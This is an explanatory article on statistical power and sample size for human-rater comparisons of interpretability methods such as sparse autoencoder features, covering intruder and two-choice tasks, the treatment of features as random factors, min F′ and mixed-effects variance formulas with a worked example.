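# Statistical power and sample size when comparing interpretability methods with human raters

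## What a comparison with human raters consists of

Interpretability research tries to explain what happens inside a neural network in terms that people can follow. A network turns each input into long lists of numbers, called activations. Much of the research looks in these for *features*, which are single units, directions or concepts that respond to something recognisable, such as tree branches in a photograph or the verb "has" in a sentence. A common tool is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that researchers train to rewrite another network's activations as a few active features from a large dictionary. There are many SAE designs, other ways to find features, and several ways to explain a feature to a person. To choose among these, researchers often ask people which features make sense to them.

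The *methods* being compared may be ways of finding features, ways of explaining them, or networks whose features people rate. Each method usually yields far more features than anyone can check. In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on six vision models and obtained 3,840 features from the smallest model and 7,680 from each of the others. In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) estimated that a full human evaluation of GoogLeNet, an older image classifier with about seven thousand units, would take more than 200,000 responses and cost about $25,000. Researchers therefore pick dozens of features per method and show them to a group of people, the *raters*. A *judgement* is one rater's answer on one trial about one feature. The researchers average each method's judgements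 into a *coherence score*, usually the share of correct answers or a mean rating, and compare the scores.

*SAEExplainer* (2026) reports a typical comparison. SAEExplainer is a language model trained to write explanations of SAE features. Three annotators read explanations of 50 features and, for each one, chose which of two texts would activate the feature. They averaged 43.67 correct answers out of 50 with SAEExplainer's explanations and 40.67 with explanations by the language model Claude. In total, that is 131 correct answers out of 150 against 122, a gap of nine. The paper gives no standard error for this gap, which leaves open whether the order would hold with another 50 features or another three annotators.

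Studies use their raters' time in very different ways. In *C²R* (2026), three annotators each made 450 predictions about 30 features from two kinds of SAE. In *From Input to Output* (2026), two researchers rated 40 features on five-point scales. Both studies used people mainly to check an automatic score. *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) had 21 participants but only two features, one for bare tree branches and one for bodies of water, because even two took participants 25 minutes on average. Results from 21 people give a fairly good estimate of how understandable those two features are, but almost no information about the rest of the dictionary.

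The type of comparison also depends on whether the methods can share features. Two ways of explaining features can be tested on the same features, in a *shared-feature comparison*. Two SAEs have different dictionaries, so each must be tested on its own features, in an *own-feature comparison*.

### Three common tasks

In an *intruder test*, the rater looks for the example that does not belong. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, built each trial from five snippets of text, each 32 tokens (words or pieces of words) long. Four of the snippets activate the feature to a similar degree. The fifth, the intruder, does not, though it activates some other feature. Highlighting marks the tokens that activate the feature in the four snippets and about as many random tokens in the intruder, so that the highlighting alone does not reveal the answer. A rater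 who guesses at random is right 20% of the time.

Paulo and Belrose did the human trials themselves, with 10 to 20 trials for most of the 56 features, and averaged 65% correct. They scored above 80% on a third of the features and below 30%, which is close to guessing, on one in seven. The same format is now common in automated scoring. *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), on a model of protein structure, also uses four genuine examples and one intruder, and counts a feature as interpretable if at least 50% of answers are correct. Each feature in that study had at least 24 trials, and with 24 trials, guessing would reach 50% less than once in a thousand times.

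The *two-choice task* is more common for images. Zimmermann and colleagues showed each rater nine reference images that activate a unit strongly and nine that activate it weakly or negatively. The rater then had to pick which of two new images activates the unit more and say how confident they were. The study covered 84 randomly chosen units in each of nine vision models, and 30 different people judged each unit. With natural images as references, raters were right about 80% of the time for all nine models, compared with 50% by chance. The two candidates in this easy version were the most extreme images in the dataset, and scores fell sharply when the candidates were slightly less extreme.

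Raters who have understood nothing about a feature can still score above the 50% expected from guessing. Colin and colleagues reran the task after replacing the strongly activating references with images from the middle of each unit's ranking, which carry almost no information about what the unit responds to. Raters should have dropped to chance, but they scored 60.0% on the network ResNet-50 and 53.6% on ViT-B/32, presumably because the weakly activating images were still there and let them rule out a candidate. In the original data, ResNet-50 had beaten ViT-B/32 by 83% to 80%. Measured against these new baselines, the order reverses, with ViT-B/32 27 points above its baseline and ResNet-50 23 points above. The gap between the baseline and 50% can vary from method to method, and adding raters doesn't correct for it.

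In the third task, raters judge whether a feature is interpretable, a question with no right answer. Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024) used this task in *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* to test whether the features of a new kind of SAE, the Gated SAE, are as understandable as those of the standard kind. Raters looked at the examples that activate a feature most, wrote down an explanation if they could find one, and rated the feature's interpretability as "Yes", "Maybe" or "No". The features came in random order, and the raters did not know which SAE each one came from. Five raters covered 150 features from one language model, and seven covered 192 from another.

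With "No" scored as 0, "Maybe" as 1 and "Yes" as 2, the Gated features scored 0.13 higher, with a 90% confidence interval from 0 to 0.26. If Gated SAEs were no better, chance would produce a result at least this favourable about 6 times in 100. Rajamanoharan and colleagues could conclude only that the two kinds were at least comparable. Because these ratings have no chance level, they also depend on how generous the rater is, and two raters may mean different things by "Maybe".

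### Samples, errors and power

The study tests 50 features, but its conclusion about the methods should also hold for the thousands of features that no rater saw and for people who did not take part. Statisticians call a factor *random* when its tested members are a sample from a larger population to which the conclusion should extend, and *fixed* when the conclusion is only about the members tested. *Intuitive Logic Revisited*, a paper on the psychology of reasoning, applies the idea of a random factor to test items as well as to people, because a researcher who tests some syllogisms usually wants to draw conclusions about syllogisms in general. One can tell the two kinds of factor apart by imagining a repeat of the study. The repeat would compare the same two methods, so method is fixed, but it could use new features and new raters, so those are random.

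Scores would then vary a little from one repeat to the next, even if the methods stayed the same. The *standard error* of an average is its standard deviation across imagined repeats of the study. In the simplest case, it equals the standard deviation of the single values divided by the square root of their number (Brysbaert, 2019, *How Many Participants Do We Have to Include in Properly Powered Experiments?*). Suppose that features differ in coherence with a standard deviation of 0.15, and that a researcher could measure each one without error. The average of 25 features would have a standard error of 0.15/√25 = 0.03. With 100 features it would be 0.015, because halving the standard error takes four times as many features.

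A comparison of two methods has two averages. With 25 different features per method, each average has a standard error of 0.03, so the difference between them has a standard error of √(0.03² + 0.03²), or about 0.042.

A *false positive* is a reported difference between methods that are actually equal. The usual test at the 5% level gives a false positive in 5 of every 100 comparisons of equal methods. Comparing more methods increases the risk. Nine models make 36 pairs, so if all nine were equally interpretable, 36 separate tests would produce 1.8 false positives on average. Zimmermann and colleagues therefore corrected their tests for the number of comparisons.

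*Power* is the probability that a study detects a real difference of a stated size. Brysbaert works it out for a simple experiment in which each participant goes through two conditions and the true effect is 0.4 standard deviations:

| Participants | Power | False positives if there is no effect |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 24% | 5% |
| 30 | 59% | 5% |
| 52 | 80% | 5% |
| 100 | 98% | 5% |

The false positive rate, shown in the last column, stays the same at every sample size, but smaller studies miss more real differences. A study with ten participants misses about three in four of them.

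Researchers often have a fixed number of raters or features, so they calculate the *smallest detectable difference* instead of the required sample size. This is the true difference that the study would detect with 80% power in a two-sided test at the 5% level. *Power calculations*, a guide from J-PAL, a research centre for randomised trials of social programmes, gives it as the standard error times the sum of two critical values. The first is 1.96, because an estimate must be at least 1.96 standard errors from zero to be significant. If the true difference were exactly that large, half of the estimates would fall short. The second is 0.84, because increasing the true difference by another 0.84 standard errors leaves only 20% of estimates short. The smallest detectable difference is therefore 2.8 standard errors.

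With 25 perfectly measured features per method, the smallest detectable difference is 2.8 × 0.042, or about 0.12. A study of this size would miss a true difference of 0.10 about one time in three. With very small samples, a multiplier of 2.8 is too low because the standard error is itself a rough estimate. With ten degrees of freedom (roughly, ten independent pieces of information about the spread), the multiplier is 3.1.

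### The running example

Real features are never measured perfectly, and raters add variation. The example below uses assumed values throughout to quantify all of this together. It has two hypothetical methods, A and B, each of which supplies its own features for a two-choice task.

| Quantity | Assumed value | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Mean share correct | 0.80 | People answer four trials in five correctly |
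| Standard deviation of true scores between features | 0.15 (variance 0.0225) | Some features are much easier to grasp than others |
| Remaining variance of a single judgement | 0.1375 | One right or wrong answer is mostly noise |
| Rater-by-method standard deviation | 0.03 (variance 0.0009) | Some people do slightly better on A, some on B |

The mean of 0.80 is roughly what Zimmermann and colleagues found for all their models. A feature's *true score* is the share of correct answers it would get from unlimited raters and trials, and the *feature variance* is the variance of true scores within a method. Features one standard deviation below and above the mean have true scores of 0.65 and 0.95. The scores cannot follow a bell curve, since a perfect 1.00 is only 1.33 standard deviations above the mean. A more realistic distribution has many features near 1.00 and a tail of low-scoring ones.

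The standard deviation of 0.15 comes from a pilot in which the first authors and other members of the laboratory judged units from two models, which differed by 0.10. The observed scores contain some noise from the limited number of trials, so the true spread in the pilot was probably a bit smaller. The intruder scores of Paulo and Belrose, however, suggest a spread wider than 0.15 for text features.

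The third value follows from the first two. If a correct answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0, answers with a mean of 0.80 have a variance of 0.80 × 0.20 = 0.16. Differences between features account for 0.0225 of this. The remaining 0.1375 is variation between answers to the same feature, caused by an easy or awkward choice of images, a lapse of attention, or a lucky guess. Its square root is 0.37, so a single answer is very weak evidence about a feature, and even the average of 30 independent answers has a standard error of about 0.07.

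Feature variance is therefore 14% of the variance of a single judgement. J-PAL calls this kind of share the intracluster correlation; here each feature is a cluster. Even a share this small matters, because collecting more answers about the same features averages out the remaining variance of 0.1375 but does not reduce the feature variance of 0.0225.

*Rater-by-method variance* is a different thing from skill. A rater who is good at the task in general is good at it for both methods, and when everyone judges features from both, general skill drops out of the difference. What stays is the rater's personal leaning. Here each rater's score on each method is shifted by a private amount with a standard deviation of 0.03, so the gap between A and B varies from rater to rater with a standard deviation of 0.03 × √2, or about 0.04. If A were truly better by 0.05 on average, about one rater in eight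 would still do better on B, however many features that rater saw. (Strictly, the 0.0009 is a part of the 0.1375, but subtracting it would change that number by less than 1%.)

The 0.03 is the least certain of the four values. A small share of the variance is at least plausible. *Power Analysis and Effect Size in Mixed Effects Models* (Brysbaert and Stevens, 2018) reports a worked example with participants and test items in which general differences between participants made up 29% of the total variance, and differences in how strongly participants responded to the experimental condition made up less than 0.1%. The corresponding share in the running example is about 0.6%. But raters who give opinions on a "Yes", "Maybe" or "No" scale could well differ more in which method they favour than raters who answer questions with a right answer.

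## Why features as well as raters must be treated as samples

Psychologists who study language faced this problem long before anyone asked people to rate features. In a typical experiment, they measure how long participants take to respond to each word in a list of nouns and a list of verbs. Researchers used to average each participant's times over the words in each list, then test whether the difference between the lists was large compared with its variation across participants. This test accounts for the chance that other participants would respond differently, but not for the chance that other nouns and verbs would give a different result.

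The psycholinguist Edmund Coleman criticised the practice in 1964, arguing that many studies of language had "little scientific point" if their conclusions applied only to the words used. Westfall, Nichols and Yarkoni (2017), in *Fixing the stimulus-as-fixed-effect fallacy in task fMRI*, quote him and imagine two titles for a paper on brain scans. In one, a brain region responds more strongly to "chair", "house" and "tree" than to "run", "pay" and "speak". In the other, it responds more strongly to nouns than to verbs. Most researchers would prefer the second title, but a test against variation between participants supports only the first.

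Herbert Clark made the argument famous in 1973 and named the mistake the *language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*. Researchers commit it when they treat words as a fixed factor in the analysis and then draw a conclusion about language in general. *Mixed-effects modeling with crossed random effects for subjects and items* (Baayen, Davidson and Bates, 2008) says that words have to be a sample because a language has far too many words and possible sentences for any experiment to use them all.

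### F1, F2 and min F′

The tests in this literature produce a number called F. In a comparison of two conditions, F is the square of the ratio of the observed difference to its standard error, so an F of 4 means that the difference is two standard errors from zero.

The *by-participant test*, F1, averages over the words to get one difference per participant, and calculates its standard error from the spread of these differences. The *by-item test*, F2, averages over the participants to get one score per word, and calculates its standard error from the spread of these scores. *The stimuli-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, a post on the blog Psychological Statistics, points out that averaging removes information that the test then cannot use. F1 does not account for how much the words differ, and F2 does not account for how differently the participants react to the two conditions.

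Clark wanted a single test that covers both. The statistic he proposed, F′, takes some work to calculate, so he also gave a lower limit for it that needs only the two ordinary results:

min F′ = F1 × F2 / (F1 + F2)

If D is the observed difference, s₁ is its by-participant standard error and s₂ is its by-item standard error, then F1 is D²/s₁², F2 is D²/s₂², and the formula for min F′ simplifies to D²/(s₁² + s₂²). The denominator combines the uncertainty from participants with the uncertainty from items.

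Suppose that 30 participants respond to ten nouns and ten verbs, with these results:

| Test | F | Difference in standard errors | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| By participant (F1) | 6.0 | 2.4 | 0.02 |
| By item (F2) | 5.0 | 2.2 | 0.04 |
| Combined (min F′) | 2.7 | 1.7 | 0.11 |

The p-value for min F′ also requires its degrees of freedom, which are (F1 + F2)² / (F1²/n₂ + F2²/n₁). The error degrees of freedom of F1 and F2 are n₁ = 29 and n₂ = 18 in this case, so min F′ has about 42 degrees of freedom.

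Both separate tests are significant at the 5% level but the combined test is not, because a difference can be more than twice s₁ and more than twice s₂, yet less than twice their combined standard error. In the worst case for large samples, s₁ and s₂ are equal and single responses contain almost no noise, so the true standard error is √2 times the one in each test. If there is no real effect, both tests will then be significant in about 17% of experiments instead of 5%.

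Many researchers nonetheless adopted the rule that F1 and F2 must each be significant. Wike and Church's 1976 comments on Clark proposed running the two tests and evaluating them together, and led to a published *Discussion of Wike and Church's comments* (1976). *Random effects structure for confirmatory hypothesis testing* (Barr, Levy and colleagues, 2013) describes how the rule became normal. For a time, the *Journal of Memory and Language* expected authors to report min F′, but it never required min F′ to be significant because many psychologists thought the test too strict. *How to deal with "The language-as-fixed-effect fallacy"* (Raaijmakers, Schrijnemakers and Gremmen, 1999) called the rule unfounded and noted that Clark had never recommended it.

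*More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy* (Forster and Dickinson, 1976) had already shown through simulations that F1 or F2 alone can produce at least ten times the intended number of false positives in extreme cases, and that requiring both does not keep the rate at its intended level. The paper also found some support for the complaint about min F′, which is very conservative when items differ little or when the conditions affect all participants in much the same way. This happens because the noise in single responses enters both s₁ and s₂, so min F′ counts it twice. With no other variation, min F′ would give a false positive in only about 0.6% of large experiments, and would miss many real effects as a result.

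The choice of test can change whether a published result is significant. Schuurman (2011) describes a study that used 48 sentences to test whether people judge a sentence as more grammatical after reading the same sentence or one with a similar structure. The difference between the two kinds of repetition was significant by F1, nearly significant by F2, and not significant by min F′ (p = 0.195).

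### The same mistake with features

In a comparison of interpretability methods, features take the place of words. Suppose that methods A and B from the running example are equally coherent. A researcher randomly draws ten features from each method and asks 200 raters to do one trial on each of the 20 features. This produces 4,000 judgements, far more than most published comparisons have.

The researcher calculates each rater's score on A and on B, then runs a by-rater test on the differences. Noise in single judgements gives these differences a variance of 2 × 0.1375/10 = 0.0275. The raters' personal leanings add 2 × 0.0009 = 0.0018, for a total of 0.0293. With 200 raters, the by-rater standard error is √(0.0293/200), or about 0.012.

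The random choice of features contributes much more error, with a standard error of √(2 × 0.0225/10), or about 0.067. This doesn't depend on the number of raters, because all 200 see the same ten features from each method. If A's ten happen to be easy, every rater's score on A goes up. The true standard error is √(0.012² + 0.067²), or about 0.068.

The by-rater test is significant whenever the two averages differ by more than 0.024. That is about a third of the true standard error, so chance alone produces a gap this large in about 73% of studies. Many of these false findings have very small p-values. With a gap of 0.068, one true standard error, F1 is about 32 and the p-value is less than one in a million. For the same data, F2 is 1.0 and min F′ is 0.97.

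A's ten features are probably easier than B's ten, as the by-rater test indicates, and another 200 raters would very likely agree. But this doesn't show that A is the better method, because B would be just as likely to come out ahead if the researcher drew new features.

Recruiting more raters makes the problem worse. The table shows how often the by-rater test finds a significant difference between the two equal methods when every rater judges every feature once. (The calculations treat the averages as normally distributed.)

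| Features per method | 20 raters | 50 raters | 200 raters | 1,000 raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 31% | 50% | 73% | 87% |
| 100 | 24% | 41% | 67% | 84% |

Using ten times as many features does little to correct the p-value from the by-rater test. The true standard error shrinks, but so does the standard error in the test, and the ratio between them hardly changes. More features do make the false differences smaller. With 200 raters, the true standard error falls from 0.068 to 0.022. But a researcher who wants a correct p-value still has to change the test or the design.

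Simulations of real psychological tasks also produce error rates this high. *Power and Type-1 Error Trade-Off in ANOVA versus Linear Mixed-Effects Models*, a Radboud University thesis, took its simulation settings from a dataset with an N of 1,590 and found false positive rates of up to 58% for an analysis that averages over the stimuli. That analysis also seemed to have more power than one that includes the stimuli as a source of variation, but most of the advantage disappeared after a correction for the false positives.

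In simulated brain-imaging experiments, Westfall and colleagues found that the ratio of the effect to its uncertainty fell when the model allowed for differences between stimuli, by an amount that depended on the balance between participants and stimuli. For stimuli that differed moderately, the drop was 67% with 64 participants and 16 stimuli, but 17% with 16 participants and 64 stimuli.

Giving every rater different features would solve the problem. Clark suggested this for words, and Westfall and colleagues confirm that the ordinary test is then correct. If each of the 200 raters judged ten features from each method that no other rater saw, differences among the features would add to the spread of the raters' scores. The by-rater test would then correctly estimate the standard error, at about 0.013. The study would need 2,000 features per method, which is impossible for many collections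 of words but possible for a large SAE dictionary.

A by-feature test goes wrong in the opposite situation, with many features and few raters. If three raters each judge 100 features from each method, the test accounts for differences between features but treats these three people's leanings as if everyone shared them. With the assumed rater-by-method standard deviation of 0.03, it gives a false positive about 10% of the time. With a standard deviation of 0.06, which is plausible for ratings of how interpretable a feature seems, the rate would be nearly 25%. Studies in this field commonly use three raters, so researchers cannot avoid the problem by switching from F1 to F2.

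### Matched and counterbalanced features

Raaijmakers and colleagues agreed with Clark about the fallacy but thought psychologists were applying the remedy too widely. They argued that the by-participant test is correct in many experiments because the design already controls for differences between items. Designs can do this by *counterbalancing*, in which every item appears in both conditions but for different participants, or by *matching*, in which each item in one condition has a similar item in the other.

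Counterbalancing works only when both methods explain the same features, as when methods A and B each explain the same ten. Half the raters see a given feature with A's explanation and half see it with B's. A feature that is hard for everyone lowers both methods' scores equally, so the large feature variance of 0.0225 cancels out of the difference between them.

A's explanations may still be better for some features and B's for others. Suppose the two methods are equally good on average, but the gap between them varies from feature to feature with a standard deviation of 0.05. This is modest compared with the gap between two unrelated features in the running example, which has a standard deviation of 0.21. In the simplest version of the study, 200 raters judge all ten features under both methods and remember nothing from one method when judging the other. The by-rater test would then give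 a significant difference 23% of the time.

These are false positives if the hypothesis is that the two methods are equally good *on average over the dictionary*. That hypothesis is true, and the by-rater test rejects it far too often. The test is right to reject the stronger hypothesis that the methods are equally good for *every* feature, which is false. Researchers who choose between two explanation methods usually care about the average. Raaijmakers's *A further look at "the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy"* (2003) discusses counterbalanced experiments in which only some of the items show an effect.

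Of these options, only matching is available for an own-feature comparison, and the matching has to be extremely close. Psychologists can match words on length and frequency, which they know affect reading times. A researcher could match SAE features on how often they activate, for example. If this removed half of the feature variance, the false positive rate in the example with ten features and 200 raters would fall only from 73% to 63%. Even if it removed 90%, the rate would be 33%.

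Matching can also change the question a study answers. If method B finds many rare features and people struggle with rare features, that is a real disadvantage of B, and matching on frequency hides it. Psychological Statistics notes that restricting which items can be included also restricts the population to which the result applies. For words, Schuurman recommends F1 after careful matching or counterbalancing, and min F′ whenever the researcher is unsure how well the matching or counterbalancing worked. With features, a researcher will almost always be unsure, because nobody knows which measurable properties make a feature easy to understand.

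### Features that nobody drew at random

Clark's argument treats the items as a random sample, but experimenters usually search for words that suit their purpose, and interpretability researchers sometimes choose features the same way. Hand-picking seems a poor reason to treat features as fixed, since another researcher would have picked different ones. But analyzing them as a random factor doesn't extend the result to the whole dictionary. *Statistical models*, a text on the analysis of language data, distinguishes the population that a sample represents from the population that interests the researcher. Hand-picked features might represent the population of "features that looked promising to the research team".

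This difficulty is much easier to avoid with features than with words. A dictionary lists all of its features, so researchers can draw a random sample by computer, as Zimmermann and colleagues did with units. Researchers who first remove some features, such as those that almost never activate, can sample at random from the rest and draw conclusions only about them.

In *Stimulus Plots* (2025), Simonsohn and two colleagues reject the whole approach that began with Coleman. They argue that psychologists should choose stimuli to rule out rival explanations of an effect rather than to represent a population. Five to ten stimuli can then be more than enough, and the results for individual stimuli matter more than the average.

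One of Simonsohn's examples is a study that used 20 pairs of stories about secret misdeeds to test whether people find it more acceptable to reveal a misdeed if it was intentional. The average ratings differed clearly, at 3.20 and 2.55, but nearly half of the pairs showed no such effect. The largest effect came from a story about a man who cut himself, either on purpose or while chopping vegetables. Simonsohn suspects that participants who wanted to reveal the deliberate cutting were trying to get the man help.

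This argument is good for experiments that test *why* something happens. It is less convincing for a comparison of methods, where the goal is to estimate an average over thousands of features and a sample of ten leaves a standard error of 0.067. Simonsohn's advice to plot the result for every stimulus is still worth following. If A beats B by 0.07 with ten features each, the entire gap could come from two of B's features scoring 0.45 instead of 0.80. A researcher who sees this in a plot can examine those two features to find out what went wrong.

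A very small set of features can also leave it unclear what the study compared. Wells and Windschitl, in *Stimulus Sampling and Social Psychological Experimentation*, argue that failing to sample stimuli threatens *construct validity*, or whether a study measures what it is meant to measure. If one dog feature represents method A and one subtle texture feature represents method B, the study may only show that people recognise dogs more easily than textures.

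### When features are fixed

If a study draws conclusions only about the features it tested, the raters are the only sample, and a by-rater analysis is correct. This would apply to the study of tree branches and bodies of water if its conclusions were limited to those two features. Winter and Grice (2021), in *Independence and generalizability in linguistics*, apply the same rule to studies that compare a few specific dialects. A team choosing an explanation method for use on only twelve particular features can likewise treat those features as fixed.

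A single feature can also be enough to disprove a general claim. For example, one feature that nobody understands refutes the claim that people can understand every feature in a dictionary. Psychological Statistics mentions this case and one other, in which the items are so alike that differences between them hardly matter, as with bars of the same brand of chocolate. SAE features are not that alike, as the wide spread of Paulo and Belrose's intruder scores shows.

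Treating features as a sample rather than as fixed greatly changes what a study can detect. With ten features per method and 200 raters, the smallest detectable difference between these two sets of features is about 0.03 (2.8 × a standard error of 0.012). For the methods in general, it is about 0.20 (about 3 × a standard error of 0.068), with the larger multiplier reflecting the small number of features. Both analyses are legitimate, as *Statistical models* says of fixed and random factors in general, but researchers who choose the narrower one should limit their conclusions to the features they tested, including in the title and abstract.

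Features are also fixed if the raters have judged every feature of interest. When raters judge n of a dictionary's N features, the feature variance in the standard error is multiplied by 1 − n/N. This makes almost no difference for ten features out of 3,840, the size of the smallest dictionary in the study by Colin and colleagues. The feature variance halves if raters judge half the dictionary and disappears if they judge all of it.

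Even if raters score every feature in a dictionary, their ratings support a conclusion about only that one trained SAE. Retraining the same kind of SAE from a different random starting point gives a somewhat different dictionary, so a conclusion about the kind of SAE, such as "Gated SAEs are at least as interpretable as standard ones", also depends on which dictionaries training happened to produce. With only one dictionary per kind, researchers can't estimate from the ratings how much the results depend on the training run.

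### From min F′ to mixed-effects models

Today, researchers rarely need min F′ because they can use a *mixed-effects model*, a regression that estimates the difference between conditions while treating participants and items as random factors. Baayen and colleagues introduced many psycholinguists to the version for crossed factors, in which every participant responds to the same items.

The model uses individual responses instead of averages and splits each one into parts. In an example by Baayen and colleagues, a participant responds to a word in 466 milliseconds, while the average for that condition is 522.2. This participant is 26.2 milliseconds faster than average, responses to this word are 28.3 milliseconds faster than average, and the remaining 2.0 milliseconds are noise. From many such responses, the model estimates how much participants and words vary, and uses both estimates to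 calculate the standard error. It can also handle missing responses and right-or-wrong answers, which the older tests handled poorly.

*Treating stimuli as a random factor in social psychology* (Judd, Westfall and Kenny, 2012) then took the argument beyond language, to experiments in which people respond to photographs of faces. The faces stand for whole social groups, yet most analyses treated the faces shown as the only ones that existed. The paper also reanalysed data from well-known studies to show the advantages of mixed-effects models. Judd, Westfall and Kenny (2017) extended the argument to clinical trials in a later review, *Experiments with More Than One Random Factor*, because a new therapy may look better only as a result of the particular therapists who provided it. They suspect that many failures to replicate psychological findings have the same kind of cause.

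Brain-imaging researchers were slower to respond. Westfall and colleagues examined 100 randomly chosen experiments and judged that 63 used several stimuli to support a conclusion about stimuli in general. They knew of no study in the field that had treated both participants and stimuli as random, except work on the statistical problem itself. They reanalysed existing datasets and found that the standard method had inflated most test statistics by 50% to 200%.

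Winter and Grice stress that a mixed-effects model helps only if the researcher includes every important source of variation, and Barr and colleagues show that an incomplete model can do worse than the old F1 and F2 tests. In the running example, a model with random effects for raters alone would give a standard error of about 0.013 for the difference between A and B. Adding features as a second random factor would raise it to about 0.068.

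## Which raters see which features, and how the variance adds up

In the example with ten features per method and 200 raters, a model that treats both features and raters as random gives a standard error of 0.068. A researcher can calculate this number before collecting data, using the assumed variances, the sample sizes, and a plan for which raters see which features.

Own-feature comparisons usually *cross* raters with methods, so that every rater judges features from both A and B. Let n be the number of features per method, r the number of raters, and k the number of judgements per feature. If every rater judges every feature once, k equals r.

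### The variance formula

A single judgement about one of A's features is the sum of five parts:

- the true average coherence of A's features
- how much easier or harder this feature is than A's average
- the rater's general skill
- the rater's personal leaning towards or away from A
- everything else

Now average all the judgements about A. The differences between features average out over n features, which leaves a variance of (feature variance)/n. The leanings average out over r raters, and everything else averages out over n × k judgements. B's average contains the same kinds of error. General skill cancels out, because the same people judged equally many features from each method. The remaining errors are independent for A and B, so their variances add up, which gives the factor of 2:

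Variance of the difference = 2 × [feature variance/n + rater-by-method variance/r + judgement variance/(n × k)]

The first term is the error from drawing, by chance, easier features for one method than for the other. The second is the error from recruiting, by chance, people who do better on one method. The third is the noise in single answers, the only term that shrinks when the same raters make more judgements about the same features.

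Suppose that ten raters each judge 50 features from each method once, for 1,000 judgements in total:

| Source of error | Calculation | Variance | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features | 2 × 0.0225/50 | 0.00090 | 55% |
| Raters' leanings | 2 × 0.0009/10 | 0.00018 | 11% |
| Single judgements | 2 × 0.1375/500 | 0.00055 | 34% |
| Total | | 0.00163 | 100% |

The standard error is √0.00163, or about 0.040, and the smallest detectable difference is about 0.11, or 11 percentage points. Doubling the number of raters would reduce the standard error to 0.036, while doubling the number of features would reduce it to 0.030. Either change would require 2,000 judgements.

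Automated scoring gives a rough check on the feature term. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, scored the same SAE with a test in which one language model describes a feature and another uses the description to predict when the feature activates. The average score had a standard deviation of 0.004 across five repeats that each drew a new sample of 1,000 features, and 0.002 across five that all used the same 1,000. If the extra variance came from the draw of features, the scores of single features would have a standard deviation of about √(1,000 × (0.004² − 0.002²)), or 0.11. This is not far from the 0.15 in the running example, but five repeats give only a crude estimate, and for a smaller SAE both standard deviations were 0.003.

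Judd and colleagues give an equivalent formula, along with versions for 14 other designs and an online power calculator. They count the features of both methods together and code the methods as +1 and −1. With this coding, their "participant slope variance" is half the rater-by-method variance, so the value to enter for the running example is 0.00045. Entering 0.0009 would double the rater term.

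### Repeated trials and shared examples

The third term assumes that the k judgements about a feature are independent apart from the feature's true score. They aren't if one rater does several trials on the same feature, because someone who has misunderstood it will tend to get all of them wrong. A rater's reaction to a particular item can have a large effect. In a study cited by Judd and colleagues, 31 people rated the attractiveness of 60 faces, and a third of the variance came from individual raters consistently liking or disliking particular faces. Extra trials by the same person do not average this out, so ten judgements from ten people give a more precise estimate of a feature's score than ten from two people.

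The images or texts that illustrate a feature are also a sample, which creates a similar problem. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) tested how much this matters for automated scores. They scored about 250 features of an SAE several times, each time with a new random draw of activating texts, and calculated how much of the variance came from stable differences between features. For an SAE trained on the small language model Pythia-160M, these differences accounted for 35% or less of the variance on all four metrics, and essentially none on two. A feature that scored well with one set of texts often scored badly with another.

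Human raters may be less sensitive to the choice of examples, but how much that choice adds to the variance depends on the study design. Suppose the choice of images shifts a feature's score with a standard deviation of 0.10, or a variance of 0.01. If every rater sees the same images for a feature, this 0.01 adds to the feature variance, and adding raters doesn't reduce it. With 50 features per method, it adds 2 × 0.01/50 = 0.0004 to the variance of the difference between methods. If each of ten raters sees a fresh draw of images, it adds only a tenth of that. Fresh draws take more work to prepare but no more of the raters' time.

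The collection of texts or images that the examples come from is harder to deal with because all features share it. On one metric, van der Ben and colleagues found that the same SAE's average score ranged from 0.57 to 0.71 across four text collections. Part of this difference may be real, since some features only respond to computer code or to encyclopaedia articles. If A and B use the same collection, a shift that affects both equally cancels out, but a shift that favours one method remains however many features the study includes.

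### Separate raters for each method

In a *nested* design, some raters judge only A and others judge only B. General skill then no longer cancels out, because B's raters may simply be better at the task than A's. If r is now the number of raters per method, nesting adds another term to the variance of the difference:

2 × (variance between raters)/r

The running example doesn't include a value for how much raters vary in general skill, so suppose the standard deviation is 0.05. There are again 50 features per method and ten judgements per feature, with twenty raters making 50 judgements each. The standard error is 0.039 if each rater judges 25 features from A and 25 from B, but 0.046 if the study is nested, with ten raters judging only A and the other ten only B. The nested study would need about 38 raters to reach a standard error of 0.039.

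The loss can be much greater for ratings without a right answer, where raters also differ in generosity. In the study of attractiveness, general differences between raters made up 15% of the variance. Features make up about the same share in the running example, so in a nested study with equal numbers of raters and features per method, raters would add about as much error as features.

Nesting can also bias the comparison, and a larger sample does not remove the bias. If the researcher recruits method A's raters in one month and method B's in another, or through different websites, the two groups may differ systematically, and that difference becomes part of the estimated difference between the methods. Assigning raters to methods at random prevents this.

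Raters in a crossed design improve with practice or get tired, so a study that showed all of A's features first couldn't separate the effect of the method from the effect of the order. Showing the features in random order, as Rajamanoharan and colleagues did, mostly solves this problem. Raters may also guess what the study is about if the two methods look very different. Judd and colleagues still recommend crossing whenever it is feasible, because it always gives more power than nesting.

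### The same features under both methods

Features can be crossed with methods as well, if both methods can use the same ones. When A and B are two ways of explaining neurons, each neuron can appear once with A's explanation and once with B's, so that its general difficulty cancels out. What remains is the *feature-by-method variance*, which measures how much each feature's score shifts up or down under a particular method. It takes the place of the feature variance in the formula:

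Variance of the difference = 2 × [feature-by-method variance/n + rater-by-method variance/r + judgement variance/(n × k)]

In the earlier counterbalancing example, the gap between the two methods varied across features with a standard deviation of 0.05. The feature-by-method variance is therefore 0.05²/2 = 0.00125, one eighteenth of the feature variance of 0.0225. With 50 features, ten raters and ten judgements per feature and method, the standard error falls from 0.040 to 0.028.

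With 21 shared features, the standard error would be the same as with 50 separate features per method. The researcher would need to prepare 21 features instead of 100 and collect 420 judgements instead of 1,000. Noise in single judgements would then be by far the largest source of error.

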